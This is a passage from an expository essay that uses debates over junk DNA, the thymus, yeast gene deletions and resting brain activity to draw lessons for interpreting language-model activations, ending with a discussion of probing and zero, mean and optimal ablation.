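ENCODE measured A, the active fraction of the genome, as 0.804. If all functional DNA is active (s = 1) and no non-functional DNA is (p = 0), the functional fraction f is also 0.804. But if p is 0.78, the same measurement implies that only 10 per cent of the genome is functional, and only about 12 per cent of active letters are. ENCODE's headline figure cannot distinguish between these cases because it does not include an estimate of p.

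The computational biologist Sean Eddy focused on how much activity to expect from random DNA. Regulatory proteins recognise short sequences, which occur throughout the genome by chance. A particular six-letter sequence should occur about once in every 4⁶ = 4,096 letters of random DNA, or more than 700,000 times in a genome the size of ours. Cells may well transcribe or bind a lot of DNA just because it happens to contain such sequences.

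Other objections concern the meaning of "function". ENCODE's definition resembles the causal-role account, but Doolittle and Brunet use "junk DNA" to mean DNA without a selected-effect function. Evidence that DNA has a causal role therefore cannot refute the claim that junk exists. Certain repeated sequences play a causal role in Huntington's disease, but that role does not explain why they are there. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (2015) compares ENCODE's reasoning to saying, after a road accident, that the pedestrian had the function of denting the car.

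Doolittle and Brunet separate three questions about a stretch of DNA: whether it has a detectable effect, whether that effect now helps the organism survive or reproduce, and whether past selection for that effect explains why the DNA is present or has its sequence. They write that ENCODE addressed only the first question.

Graur and colleagues also argued that the conclusion is evolutionarily implausible. If 80 per cent of the genome is functional but selection preserves less than 10 per cent, then at least 70 per cent must keep its function indefinitely even though no mutation there is ever harmful. A newborn carries roughly 70 new mutations. About 56 of these would fall in functional DNA if 80 per cent of the genome were functional, compared with 7 if 10 per cent were. Many mutations in functional DNA are harmless, but selection would still have far more harmful ones to remove. The objection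 is weaker for functions that don't depend on the exact sequence, such as filling the nucleus, but ENCODE's supporters mostly meant genes and their regulation.

Doolittle (2013), in *Is junk DNA bunk?*, proposed a thought experiment that tests ENCODE's definition without first settling what "function" means. Imagine that researchers apply the same definition to organisms with much larger genomes than ours, such as lungfish. If they find about as many functional elements as in humans, then most of the lungfish's additional DNA is junk, or at best structural. If the number of elements instead rises with genome size, there are three possible explanations:

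- The lungfish is more complex than we are.
- ENCODE's definition includes many sites that biologists would not normally call functional.
- The lungfish performs the same functions in a more diffuse way, using more DNA for each.

Doolittle thought that good cases could be made for the last two possibilities. If the definition of function is too broad, p is high and the inference from activity to function fails. But if larger genomes spread the same functions over more DNA, much of that DNA does contribute something, although an equally complex organism could manage with less.

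### The case for more function

Manolis Kellis and other members of the consortium replied in 2014 that no single method can determine how much of the genome is functional, and they compared three. Geneticists can alter a sequence and look for an effect, but they may miss the effect if another sequence compensates or if it appears only under conditions they did not test. Evolutionary biologists can look for sequences that have changed less than expected, but this method overlooks functions that are new or that many different sequences could perform. Biochemical maps are less selective than either, but they show where DNA is active and in which cells. Doolittle and Brunet quote the reply's conclusion that each approach "provides complementary information" and welcome its more careful language.

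The evolutionary method has serious limits. To judge whether a sequence has changed unusually little, researchers compare it with DNA assumed to change without selection, usually old transposable elements. *Raising the estimate of functional human sequences* (2007) points out that if selection preserves some of these elements too, the method underestimates the functional share. It also notes that many RNAs with known functions are not conserved between distantly related species. If that is common, an estimate of 5 per cent is a lower bound.

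The consortium also had evidence that biochemical activity correlates with selection. Regulatory proteins recognise short sequences but bind only some copies of them. The consortium's researchers found that the bound copies had changed less during mammalian evolution, and varied less among living people, than unbound copies that should bind the protein equally well. Sequences found only in primates also showed signs of selection when the researchers pooled them. Most of the single-letter variants that studies had linked to disease lay in or near ENCODE's elements outside protein-coding genes.

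This evidence shows that an active sequence is more likely to have a function than an inactive one, but not that most active sequences do, since strong selection on a minority can change the average for the whole group. The reply therefore defends ENCODE's maps better than it defends the figure of 80.4 per cent. Kellis and his co-authors considered the maps far more important than any provisional estimate of how much of the genome is functional.

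Later work narrowed the definition. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020), from the same project, requires biochemical activities to have "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* (2015) combined 22 kinds of evidence, including conservation and biochemical signals, and classed 33.3 per cent of the genome as functional, using a probability cut-off of 0.5. The paper notes that other methods give drastically different results.

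### A random genome as a baseline

In 2013 Eddy proposed putting millions of letters of random DNA into a cell, running ENCODE's tests on it, and comparing the results with those for the natural genome. Random DNA has no history of selection, so any activity in it shows what the cell does by default. Scientists call such a baseline a null model. If random DNA were as active as the natural genome, the activity ENCODE's tests detect would be very poor evidence of function.

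Nobody has yet done this on the scale Eddy had in mind, but Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) did a smaller version in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*. They reversed a stretch of 100,667 letters around the human gene *HPRT1*. The reversed sequence has the same proportions of letters and the same pattern of repeats, but no longer contains the gene or its evolved controls. They put the original and the reversed version into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells.

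In yeast, both versions were active along their whole length, with about three times as many transcription start sites per 100,000 letters as yeast's own genome. The researchers then tested eight of these start sites by placing a gene for making histidine, a nutrient, after each one in a separate yeast strain that could not otherwise make it. All eight strains grew without added histidine, so the cells were producing usable protein from accidental start sites. Camellato and colleagues cite similar results from other groups' experiments in yeast with a random 18,000-letter sequence, a 244,000-letter sequence designed to store data, and human and bacterial chromosomes.

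The mouse cells, by contrast, transcribed the original human gene normally but showed no transcription of the reversed version above background. Sequencing detected zero to four RNA fragments from it, fewer than the 10 to 30 typical of equally long stretches of mouse DNA without genes. Mammalian DNA contains few CG pairs, but reversal turns every GC into a CG, which raised their number from 1,202 to 4,499. Because CG pairs attract a chemical mark that silences DNA, Camellato and colleagues built another version without any, to rule out this side effect as the cause. The silencing mark disappeared, but the DNA remained inactive.

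p is high in yeast, so transcription there is weak evidence of function. It looks low in mouse stem cells, which supports ENCODE's inference more than its critics might have expected. However, Camellato and colleagues also suggest that much of the very faint transcription recorded across mammalian genomes is a measurement artefact, and that only transcription well above this level may be functional.

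The mouse result comes from one sequence in one kind of cell, while ENCODE counted activity in any of 147 cell types. Other researchers have found that short random sequences can switch on genes in fruit fly embryos, though mostly not in early ones, so embryonic stem cells may show unusually little activity. Eddy objected in 2024 that 100,000 letters are too few to establish a baseline, since transcription in the natural genome is patchy at that scale.

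In *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026) addressed the question of scale with Puffin-D, a neural network that predicts from a DNA sequence where human cells will start transcribing it. They gave it the whole human genome, a reversed version and several shuffled ones. Some shuffles kept the frequency of each pair of neighbouring letters, and others kept only the frequencies of single letters.

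| Version of the genome | Predicted start sites | Share of natural number |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2,258,412 | 100% |
| Reversed | 522,771 | 23% |
| Shuffled locally, letter pairs preserved | 444,570 | 20% |
| Shuffled widely, letter pairs preserved | 17,272 | 0.8% |
| Shuffled locally, single letters preserved | 8,498 | 0.4% |
| Shuffled widely, single letters preserved | 101 | 0.004% |

The baseline therefore ranges from almost zero to nearly a quarter of the number found in natural DNA, depending on what the randomisation preserves. A fair baseline should preserve the local mix of letters if that mix results from biases in how mutations arise. But if selection produced the mix, preserving it includes some of the effect researchers want to measure in the baseline.

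Adey and colleagues conclude that chance does not explain most transcription start sites. Selection might explain them, for example if the RNA is useful or if the act of transcription helps regulate nearby genes. But the paper also considers that biases in mutation could create start sites unusually often without benefiting the organism. Activity above the baseline therefore needs an explanation, but function is only one possible explanation. In repeated sequences, which are mostly transposable elements and make up about 40 per cent of the genome, the predicted number of start sites did not exceed the baseline.

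These results depend on Puffin-D being right about DNA unlike any it was trained on. Adey and colleagues checked it against the two reversed sequences from the mouse experiment, and it correctly predicted no transcription in either. This is a weak test, because a model that predicted no transcription for any unfamiliar DNA would also pass it. Start sites also can't be compared directly with ENCODE's figure of 62 per cent, which includes every letter that appears in RNA, because transcription from a single start site can run through many thousands of letters.

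The baseline may also differ between signatures. Adey and colleagues discuss another computer study, which predicted similar patterns of chromatin (DNA together with the proteins that package it) for random and natural human DNA. They suggest this is because a cell has to package any DNA somehow. If so, a histone mark is weaker evidence of function than a transcription start site, even though ENCODE counted both equally.

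### Useful sequences in a mostly unused class

Plenty of non-coding DNA has a function. *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) notes that biologists had known this for decades, and lists sequences that control genes, mark where DNA copying begins, protect the ends of chromosomes, or produce RNAs that the cell uses directly. One such RNA, from the gene *XIST*, shuts down one of the two X chromosomes in the cells of female mammals. Some transposable elements have also come to regulate nearby genes.

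Each discovery of this kind shows that "non-coding" does not mean "useless", but it is little evidence of how much DNA is useless. ENCODE identified 399,124 regions that resembled enhancers and 70,292 that resembled promoters, the two main kinds of regulatory sequence. If all of them were real and each depended on 300 specific letters, together they would need about 141 million letters, or 4.7 per cent of the genome. That is almost four times as much as the protein-coding exons, but more than 90 per cent of the genome would remain unexplained.

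Transposable elements can copy themselves, which is enough to explain why our genome has so many. The useful ones don't explain why the others are there. Doolittle and Brunet reject the idea that our genome keeps these elements because a few may prove useful one day, since natural selection cannot favour a sequence for a benefit its descendants might provide many generations later.

It would also be a mistake to call a sequence junk just because nobody has found its function. The evidence that much of the genome is junk comes from comparing genome sizes and from how little of the sequence selection preserves, and it doesn't depend on how thoroughly anyone has studied a particular stretch. Doolittle and Brunet estimate that perhaps 90 per cent of the genome makes no sequence-dependent contribution to fitness. The random-DNA experiments make it harder to dismiss all unexplained transcription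 as noise, but they don't overturn that estimate.

### What carries over to a trained network

Several rules from this dispute apply to any large system of active parts, including a language model:

- Before treating activity as evidence of function, find out how often parts without that function show the same activity. For a language model, an untrained network can provide one such comparison.
- State which properties the baseline preserves, since changing them can change the answer enormously.
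- When activity exceeds the baseline, test explanations other than function, such as a bias in the process that produced the parts.
- Judge a class by a representative sample. A few well-understood members may be exceptions.
- Do not assume that a part is useful because removing it does harm.

Doolittle and Brunet illustrate the last of these with two genes, one that makes a toxin and one that makes an antitoxin. Deleting the antitoxin gene harms the organism, but deleting both genes does not. If the antitoxin activity existed before the toxin arose, selection may never have favoured it for protecting against the toxin, although selection now preserves it for that reason. Similarly, a component of a network might only cancel an unwanted effect of another component. Removing it alone would make the model worse, so researchers would have to remove both to find out whether the pair achieves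 anything.

Genomes and networks also differ in how much can be learned from activity alone. A cell can leave a stretch of DNA silent, as the mouse cells did, so activity there carries some information. A transformer computes every entry of its residual stream for every token, and these entries are almost never exactly zero, so knowing that one is active is even less informative. Activity becomes informative only when researchers ask a more specific question, such as which inputs make an activation unusually large.

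Language models have no equivalent of the C-value paradox, the finding that genome size does not track an organism's complexity. Developers choose the number of parameters, no component can fill the network with copies of itself, and larger models of the same design usually predict text better. The strongest argument for junk DNA therefore does not apply to them. Gradient descent also adjusts every parameter at each step, while natural selection can barely act on the tiny disadvantage of carrying one more useless stretch of DNA. A network may still contain a great deal of useless activity, but we cannot use the genome to estimate how much.

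Experiments are far easier to run on neural networks than on genomes. Anyone with the code for a language model can fill a full-sized copy with random parameters, but geneticists cannot yet build a random genome as large as the human one.

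## Organs, genes and brain signals once thought useless

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a part does nothing because removing it changed nothing or its activity seems unrelated to the task. Immunologists once drew this conclusion about the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, and neuroscientists long treated much brain activity as noise. Some parts really have lost their function, though, so researchers need to know what kind of evidence can show this.

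### The thymus before 1961

The thymus is large in infants and gradually turns to fat with age. Miller (2014) writes in *Revisiting Thymus Function* that early twentieth-century doctors thought a small thymus was normal in infants. They had mostly seen the organ in children who had died of illnesses such as diphtheria, and the stress of illness shrinks it. When a child with a normal thymus died under anaesthetic, they blamed the organ's size, and some prescribed radiation to shrink large thymuses.

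By the 1950s, immunologists had several reasons to think that the thymus played no part in immunity:

- Lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) from the thymus were poor at starting immune reactions when researchers transferred them to other animals.
- Lymphocytes travelled from the blood into the spleen and lymph nodes, but very few settled in the thymus.
- The thymus did not form the antibody-producing cells that were prominent in the spleen and lymph nodes, even in immunised animals.
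- Nobody had documented an immune defect in mice that lost the thymus as adults.

Many scientists concluded that the thymus was a vestigial organ where lymphocytes went to die. In 1963, the immunologist Peter Medawar still thought the presence of lymphocytes there was "an evolutionary accident of no very great significance".

The observations were mostly sound, but they didn't support the conclusion. The first three show that the thymus doesn't do the same job as the spleen and lymph nodes, but not whether it does a different one. The fourth shows only that adult mice can manage without it under ordinary laboratory conditions.

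### Miller's newborn mice

Miller was studying a virus that causes leukaemia in mice, not the function of the thymus. The disease began in the thymus, and the virus had to be given at birth to cause many cases. To find out whether the virus could multiply only in a newborn's thymus, he removed the organ at birth, before giving the virus. The mice grew well at first, but after weaning many wasted away and died, including those that never received the virus.

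These mice had very few lymphocytes, so Miller tested their immune systems with skin grafts from other strains. According to *Transplant Tolerance, Not Only Clonal Deletion*, normal mice and mice that had a sham operation, which left the thymus in place, rejected the grafts in 10 to 11 days. Mice whose thymus was removed within 16 hours of birth kept the grafts for 41 to more than 100 days. Mice whose thymus was removed five days after birth still rejected grafts.

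Miller also undid the damage by grafting thymus tissue into the mice. If the tissue came from a foreign strain, the mice later accepted skin from that strain in particular. In another experiment, he grafted a thymus whose cells he could identify by their chromosomes, and found that 15 to 20 per cent of the dividing cells he examined in the spleen had come from it. Removing the thymus had shown that it mattered, and these experiments showed that it supplies the lymphocytes now known as T cells and makes them tolerate the body's own tissue.

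Removing the thymus from adults had been misleading because long-lived lymphocytes already circulate through the body by adulthood, and they remain after the operation. When researchers destroyed these cells with radiation and gave the mice bone marrow to keep them alive, the adult mice needed their thymus to rebuild their immune systems.

Sceptics suggested that the result was peculiar to one strain of mice, that the animals were in poor health, or that the thymus could not do the same in humans. Other laboratories soon confirmed the findings in mice. *The thymus road to a T cell* explains that babies born without a thymus because of a genetic defect have a severe immune deficiency, which kills them in their first years if untreated.

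### Do adults still need it?

Surgeons continued to remove the thymus from adults during heart operations, often just to reach the heart more easily. In 2023, David Scadden and his colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital published a study of the consequences, comparing 1,146 patients who had lost the thymus with an equal number who had chest surgery but kept it, matched by age, sex and race (Science News, *The thymus withers away after puberty*). *Survival and autoimmune risks post-thymectomy* (Tsirkin, Khateb and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main results, and a press release from Mass General (2023) adds the comparison with the general population.

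| Outcome | Thymus removed | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within five years | 8.1% | 2.8% | 2.9 |
| Cancer within five years | 7.4% | 3.7% | 2.0 |
| Autoimmune disease, leaving out patients with certain earlier illnesses | 12.3% | 7.9% | 1.5 |
| Death, in patients followed for more than five years | 9.0% | 5.2% (US population) | 1.7 |

The study cannot establish Scadden's conclusion, in the press release, that the thymus is "absolutely required for health", because surgeons did not choose at random whose thymus to remove. Many patients had a tumour of the thymus or myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles. Detterbeck and Kaminski (2024), in *Deep dive into the NEJM study suggesting health consequences after thymectomy*, question the choice of comparison patients, the matching, and the period in which the differences appeared. The ratio for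 deaths is also much lower when patients are compared with the general population, although that analysis covers a different set of patients.

Outcomes after thymus removal seem to depend heavily on the reason for surgery. Tsirkin and colleagues found no deaths and no new cancers among 41 patients whose thymus was removed to treat myasthenia gravis. Of 65 patients who had the operation for other reasons, nine died and 18 developed cancer, and 14 of those 18 already had a thymus tumour. The groups were small and differed in age, but they show how easily the effects of the illness can be mistaken for effects of the operation.

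Other comparisons found no excess deaths. *Controversies and consensus on immune function and long-term health risks* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish analysis that used hernia patients as controls and found a death rate 7 per cent lower after thymus removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another study compared 398 patients who had the thymus removed with 398 who had other heart or chest surgery, and found that deaths were no more common in the first group at five or ten years.

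*Thymectomy and Cancer* (Vessey and Doll, 1972) reported a much older null result. It followed 382 patients with myasthenia gravis after thymectomy. Five died of tumours outside the thymus, compared with 5.5 expected from national rates. If the operation had doubled the risk, we would expect 11 deaths, and the probability of seeing five or fewer would be only about 4 per cent. If it had raised the risk by half, that probability would be about 17 per cent. The study is therefore fair evidence against a doubling of cancer deaths in such patients over the follow-up period, but weak evidence against a smaller increase.

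In *Thymic health consequences in adults*, Bernatz, Prudente and colleagues (2026) used chest scans rather than surgery to study the thymus. They trained a neural network to estimate how much of the thymus had not yet turned to fat, and applied it to scans of 25,031 current and former heavy smokers. Over 12 years, 13.4 per cent of the quarter with the most remaining thymus tissue died, compared with 25.5 per cent of the quarter with the least. The death rate in the top quarter was 51 per cent lower before adjustment, 33 per cent lower after adjusting for age, sex and smoking, and 23 per cent lower after also adjusting for weight and existing illnesses. In a second, smaller group, the difference in overall mortality was no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

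Bernatz and colleagues acknowledge that disease may shrink the thymus, as it did in the children with diphtheria, rather than a shrunken thymus causing disease. People with a well-preserved thymus had far fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease, but *Adult thymectomy is associated with increased mortality risk from cancer* (Kooshesh, Foy and colleagues, 2025) found no increase in such deaths after the thymus was removed. If losing thymus tissue caused cardiovascular disease, removing the whole organ should cause it too, so the scans may partly measure general health.

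There is better evidence that the adult thymus still makes T cells. When a T cell assembles its receptor in the thymus, it cuts out a small loop of DNA. This loop is not copied when the cell later divides, so a high number of loops indicates many recently made cells. Scadden's team counted the loops in 22 patients without a thymus and 19 controls, on average 14 years after surgery. For one main type of T cell, Zhao and colleagues give the result as 526 loops per microgram of DNA in the patients without a thymus and 1,451 in the controls. The groups were small and unmatched, but the difference is what one would expect if the adult thymus produces T cells. It is still uncertain how much adults need those extra cells.

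### Yeast genes in one medium and in many

Geneticists have tested whether a gene has no function if deleting it has no effect, using nearly every gene of baker's yeast. An international consortium built a collection of strains that each lack one gene. For about 80 per cent of the genes, complete deletion has no obvious effect when the yeast grows in a nutrient-rich medium.

In 2008, Maureen Hillenmeyer and her colleagues ran 1,144 growth tests on these strains, exposing them to different chemicals and environmental stresses. They found that 97 per cent of the deletions affected growth in at least one test. So at least 77 of every 80 genes that had seemed dispensable in the rich medium mattered under some other condition, and it would have been wrong to infer from the first result that they did nothing.

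The 97 per cent figure needs the same scrutiny as ENCODE's 80 per cent, since it also counts anything that shows an effect in at least one of many tests. If each test gave a false alarm only 0.3 per cent of the time, a gene with no effect would still have a 97 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 1,144 independent tests. How much of the 97 per cent is real therefore depends on how strict the threshold was. Even a real effect may not be a selected-effect function, since a gene that helps yeast survive a synthetic drug didn't evolve for that purpose.

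Gene activity in yeast poorly predicted which genes mattered. In 2002 Guri Giaever and her colleagues looked for genes that yeast switched on more strongly under particular growth conditions. In four of the conditions, fewer than 7 per cent of these genes were necessary for the best growth. The deletion experiments also show that a gene can be needed under conditions nobody has tested. Similarly, a component of a language model that makes no difference on one set of test prompts may matter on another.

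### Necessary genes with no known function

Clyde Hutchison and his colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute removed as many genes as they could from a synthetic *Mycoplasma* bacterium, and reported in 2016 that they had reduced it from 901 genes to 473. They could not say exactly what 149 of the remaining genes did, almost a third of the total. They knew the general type of activity for some of these, such as moving something across the cell membrane, but not for the others.

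Most of these genes were essential to the cell, and others only made it grow at a reasonable speed. Removing them had shown that they mattered, but not why. Similarly, altering Pythia's "mystery" features changes the verb for unknown reasons.

Deleting genes one at a time had also misled the team. Some genes looked dispensable only because another gene did the same essential job, and the cell died when both were missing. The minimal cells lived and divided, but they came in irregular shapes and sizes. In 2021 James Pelletier and his colleagues found that restoring seven of the removed genes together made division look normal again, and five of the seven had no known function. Anyone who checked only whether the cells lived would have concluded that all seven genes did nothing.

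### The resting brain

The claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains has no single source. The psychologist William James wrote in 1907 that we use only a small part of our mental and physical resources, and the preface to a 1936 self-help bestseller turned this into ten per cent. Early researchers may also have encouraged the idea when they stimulated large areas of the cortex with electricity, saw no movement and called those areas "silent".

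The brain's "silent" areas were called that because stimulating them did not move a muscle. Damage to many of them impairs language, planning or attention, and brain scans have found no large region that is permanently idle. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of a resting body's energy. Natural selection would be unlikely to maintain an organ that uses this much energy if most of it did nothing, although this doesn't show what any particular region does.

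Most of this energy use continues when a person has nothing to do, and a demanding task typically raises it by less than 5 per cent. In early imaging studies, researchers subtracted a scan taken at rest from one taken during a task, which hid the resting activity. In 1997 Gordon Shulman and his colleagues pooled several such studies and found a set of regions that consistently became less active when people began a task. Marcus Raichle and his colleagues argued in 2001 that this reflected an organised "default mode" of brain function, and the regions became known as the default mode network.

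Many studies have since linked the network to daydreaming, remembering one's past and imagining the future. These links are mostly correlations. Daydreaming cannot be the whole explanation, because Justin Vincent and his colleagues found similar coordinated activity in anaesthetised monkeys in 2007. Some evidence about individual regions is causal. Bertossi and Ciaramelli reported in 2016 that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which belongs to the network, mind-wandered less. But damage removes everything a region does, so it can't show that the brain uses the slow fluctuations recorded at rest for mind-wandering.

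### Noise that followed the animal's movements

A neuron in the visual cortex responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture. Researchers usually averaged the responses over many presentations and treated the variation as noise. Two studies of mice in 2019 found that much of this variation correlated with the animals' movements.

Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and their colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice in darkness. The neurons' activity had a rich structure, and the researchers could predict part of it from the mouse's facial movements on video. When they showed the mice pictures, the movement-related activity continued, mostly along directions in activity space perpendicular to those carrying visual information. Other neurons could therefore respond to one kind of information without much interference from the other.

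Simon Musall, Matthew Kaufman and their colleagues recorded activity across the cortex of mice making trained decisions. Movements that the task did not require, such as those of the whiskers and hind limbs, explained more of this activity than the task did. Some of these movements happened at the same point in every trial, so averaging across trials did not remove their effect, and activity that looked like part of a decision could reflect a movement instead.

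Both studies show that the supposed noise carries information about movement, but neither shows that the visual cortex uses it. The brain might need this information to distinguish the animal's own motion from motion in the world, or the signals might reach the visual cortex as a by-product of arousal or of how widely the brain is connected. To test these possibilities, researchers would have to alter the movement-related activity without altering the movement, then test the animal's vision.

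The finding may not hold for all mammals. In 2023 Bharath Talluri and his colleagues found that movement explained little of the activity in the visual cortex of macaques beyond its effect on what the animals saw.

### What "vestigial" means

In biology, a vestigial part is one that evolution has reduced or changed so that it no longer performs its main ancestral role. It may do nothing, or it may still serve another purpose. Darwin noted in *On the Origin of Species* that an organ with two purposes can lose the more important one and still serve the other perfectly well.

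The blind mole-rat's tiny eyes lie under the skin and cannot form images, so they are vestigial as organs of sight. They still detect light, which the animal uses to keep its internal clock in step with day and night. The eyes are vestigial despite this function, because the word describes how they compare with those of the animal's sighted ancestors.

A clearer case of lost function is the broken human copy of the gene that most mammals use for the last step in making vitamin C. Biologists know what the gene used to do, so they can check people in the condition where it would matter. People who get no vitamin C from food develop scurvy, so the gene no longer does its old job. This is much stronger evidence of lost function than removing something and seeing no effect.

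The thymus did not fit the definition of vestigial even when immunologists thought it useless, because they had no evidence that it had played a larger role in ancestral species. It shrinks with age, but that change happens within one lifetime, not over evolution. Calling an attention head vestigial also requires evidence that it has lost an earlier function, and even a vestigial head might still do something else.

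### How the labels fared

| Label | Evidence for it | What revised or upheld it | Error or sound inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thymus has no role in immunity | Adult mice seemed healthy without it | Removal at birth left mice unable to reject grafts, and new thymus tissue restored immunity | Tested after the organ had already built up a stock of cells |
| The adult thymus is unimportant | It turns to fat, and surgeons saw no immediate harm | Adults without one make fewer new T cells, but studies of mortality conflict | Correct to doubt the label, too early to say that removal shortens lives |
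| Most yeast genes are dispensable | About 80% of deletions have no obvious effect in rich medium | 97% affected growth in at least one of 1,144 tests | Generalised from a single condition |
| Genes missing from the minimal cell do nothing | The cell lives without them | Seven of them together restored normal division | Measured only survival |
| Most of the brain is idle | Stimulating "silent" areas caused no movement | Damage to these areas impairs language, planning or attention | Looked for the wrong kind of effect |
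| Rest is a blank baseline | Researchers subtracted it from task activity | Some regions are consistently more active at rest | Assumed what needed testing; the function of the resting activity is still unclear |
| Variable responses in mouse visual cortex are noise | They did not follow the picture shown | Part of the variation follows the animal's movements | Mistook "unrelated to the task" for "random"; so far only a correlate |
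| The mole-rat's eyes are vestigial | They are tiny, covered by skin and cannot form images | Upheld, although they still set the internal clock | Sound, because the label doesn't mean useless |
| The human vitamin C gene has lost its old function | The sequence is broken | Upheld by scurvy in people who lack dietary vitamin C | Sound, because the test matches the ancestral function |

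## Removing and replacing activations to see whether they matter

Biologists studying the broken vitamin C gene knew which effect to look for. Interpretability researchers rarely know which effect of an activation to look for, but they can remove the activation, restore it and rerun the same prompt as often as they like. What they learn depends on what they replace the activation with, what else they remove and which prompts they try.

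### Information a model carries but does not use

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. A probe for grammatical number, for example, takes the activation vector at "dogs" and predicts "plural". If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the activations contain information about number. By 2020, a growing number of studies treated such results as evidence that the model relied on the property.

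Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that inference by training some networks on data where the property could not help with the task. The networks read two sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Some learned from ordinary sentence pairs, and others from an equally large set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense was no guide to the answer. Probes still predicted the tense of new sentences about equally well from both groups. For one type of network, the probes were right 82.9 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 82.8 per cent after past-tense training, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

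Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial vectors, the two figures fell to 63.8 and 63.1 per cent. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task to see whether networks encode noise. The networks had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but probes could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors encoded less information about the c.

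Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and measured what happened. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They trained a linear probe with direction w and then deleted that direction from each activation vector h:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

They trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

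| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions deleted | BERT's word accuracy before | After | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

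Probes could easily predict where phrases start, yet deleting this information did no harm. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more harm than deleting random directions. The last row is hard to interpret because deleting 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors leaves only 30, and deleting random directions instead did nearly as much damage.

The result for phrases also depended on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy was so high because it could. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy before any deletion was 57.7 per cent. Deleting information about where phrases start lowered it by 0.8 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by about 0.3. The researchers deleted the information only just before BERT's final prediction step, and they suggest that BERT may use it earlier.

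*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about single features in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. The researchers studied a probe for truthfulness while prompting the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only about 12 per cent of the top latents appeared on both lists. Ablating the shared latents flipped 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Ablating equally large sets from the probe's list alone flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random latents flipped 1 per cent.

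The shared latents had a large effect partly because the researchers had selected them for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, when they ranked latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The evidence is firmer that alignment with a successful probe was a poor guide to what the model used. In one test, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", so the ablation pushed the model towards one answer rather than making it honest.

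*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six sizes of Pythia model through training, at eight checkpoints each. Probes could predict the target property almost perfectly from the first checkpoint onwards. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had an effect distinguishable from that of adding random directions in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of those five, it moved the model away from the right answer. At the threshold used, about two of the 48 would stand out by chance. Early in training, the larger models' unsteered answers were barely better than guessing, so there was little behaviour to steer, but the later null results need another explanation.

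A model can also fail to report information that its activations contain. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) disturbed the activations of OLMo models while they read short lists of sentences, then asked them where the disturbance was. A probe could recover the location even when the model's answer was wrong. A probe supports only the lowest claim on the ladder set out earlier, that the information is present.

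### What to put in an activation's place

Later layers need some number to work with, so researchers who remove an activation have to choose a replacement. Barez and colleagues write the effect of replacing the activations of a component S as

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde{h}]})\big)$$

Here f is the model, x the prompt and h̃ the replacement. M is a score for the output, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

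*Zero ablation* replaces the activation with 0. *Mean ablation* uses its average over a set of prompts. *Resampling ablation* uses its value on another prompt, picked at random. *Optimal ablation*, which Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed in 2024, uses whichever constant gives the lowest average loss L:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow a]})\big)\big]$$

Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt, and a later neuron adds this to a signal x, subtracts 6 and sets negative results to zero. For signals of 2, 3 and 4, the neuron outputs 1, 2 and 3. Under zero ablation it outputs 0 each time, so the component looks vital. Under mean ablation the 5 is replaced by its mean, which is also 5, so nothing changes and the component looks irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the neuron needs the 5 but the 5 carries no information about the prompt. A developer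 could remove the component and have the neuron subtract 1 instead of 6. Some very large activations in language models are nearly constant, so the choice between zero and mean ablation matters a great deal for them.

Mean ablation can mislead too. A component might output 0 on half of all prompts and 10 on the rest, so that its mean output of 5 never occurs. If later layers use only the output's distance from 5, it makes no difference whether the component outputs 0 or 10. But mean ablation sets that distance to 0, which never happens in ordinary use, and this could seriously damage the model's performance. Optimal ablation would set the output to 0 or 10, which would have no effect.

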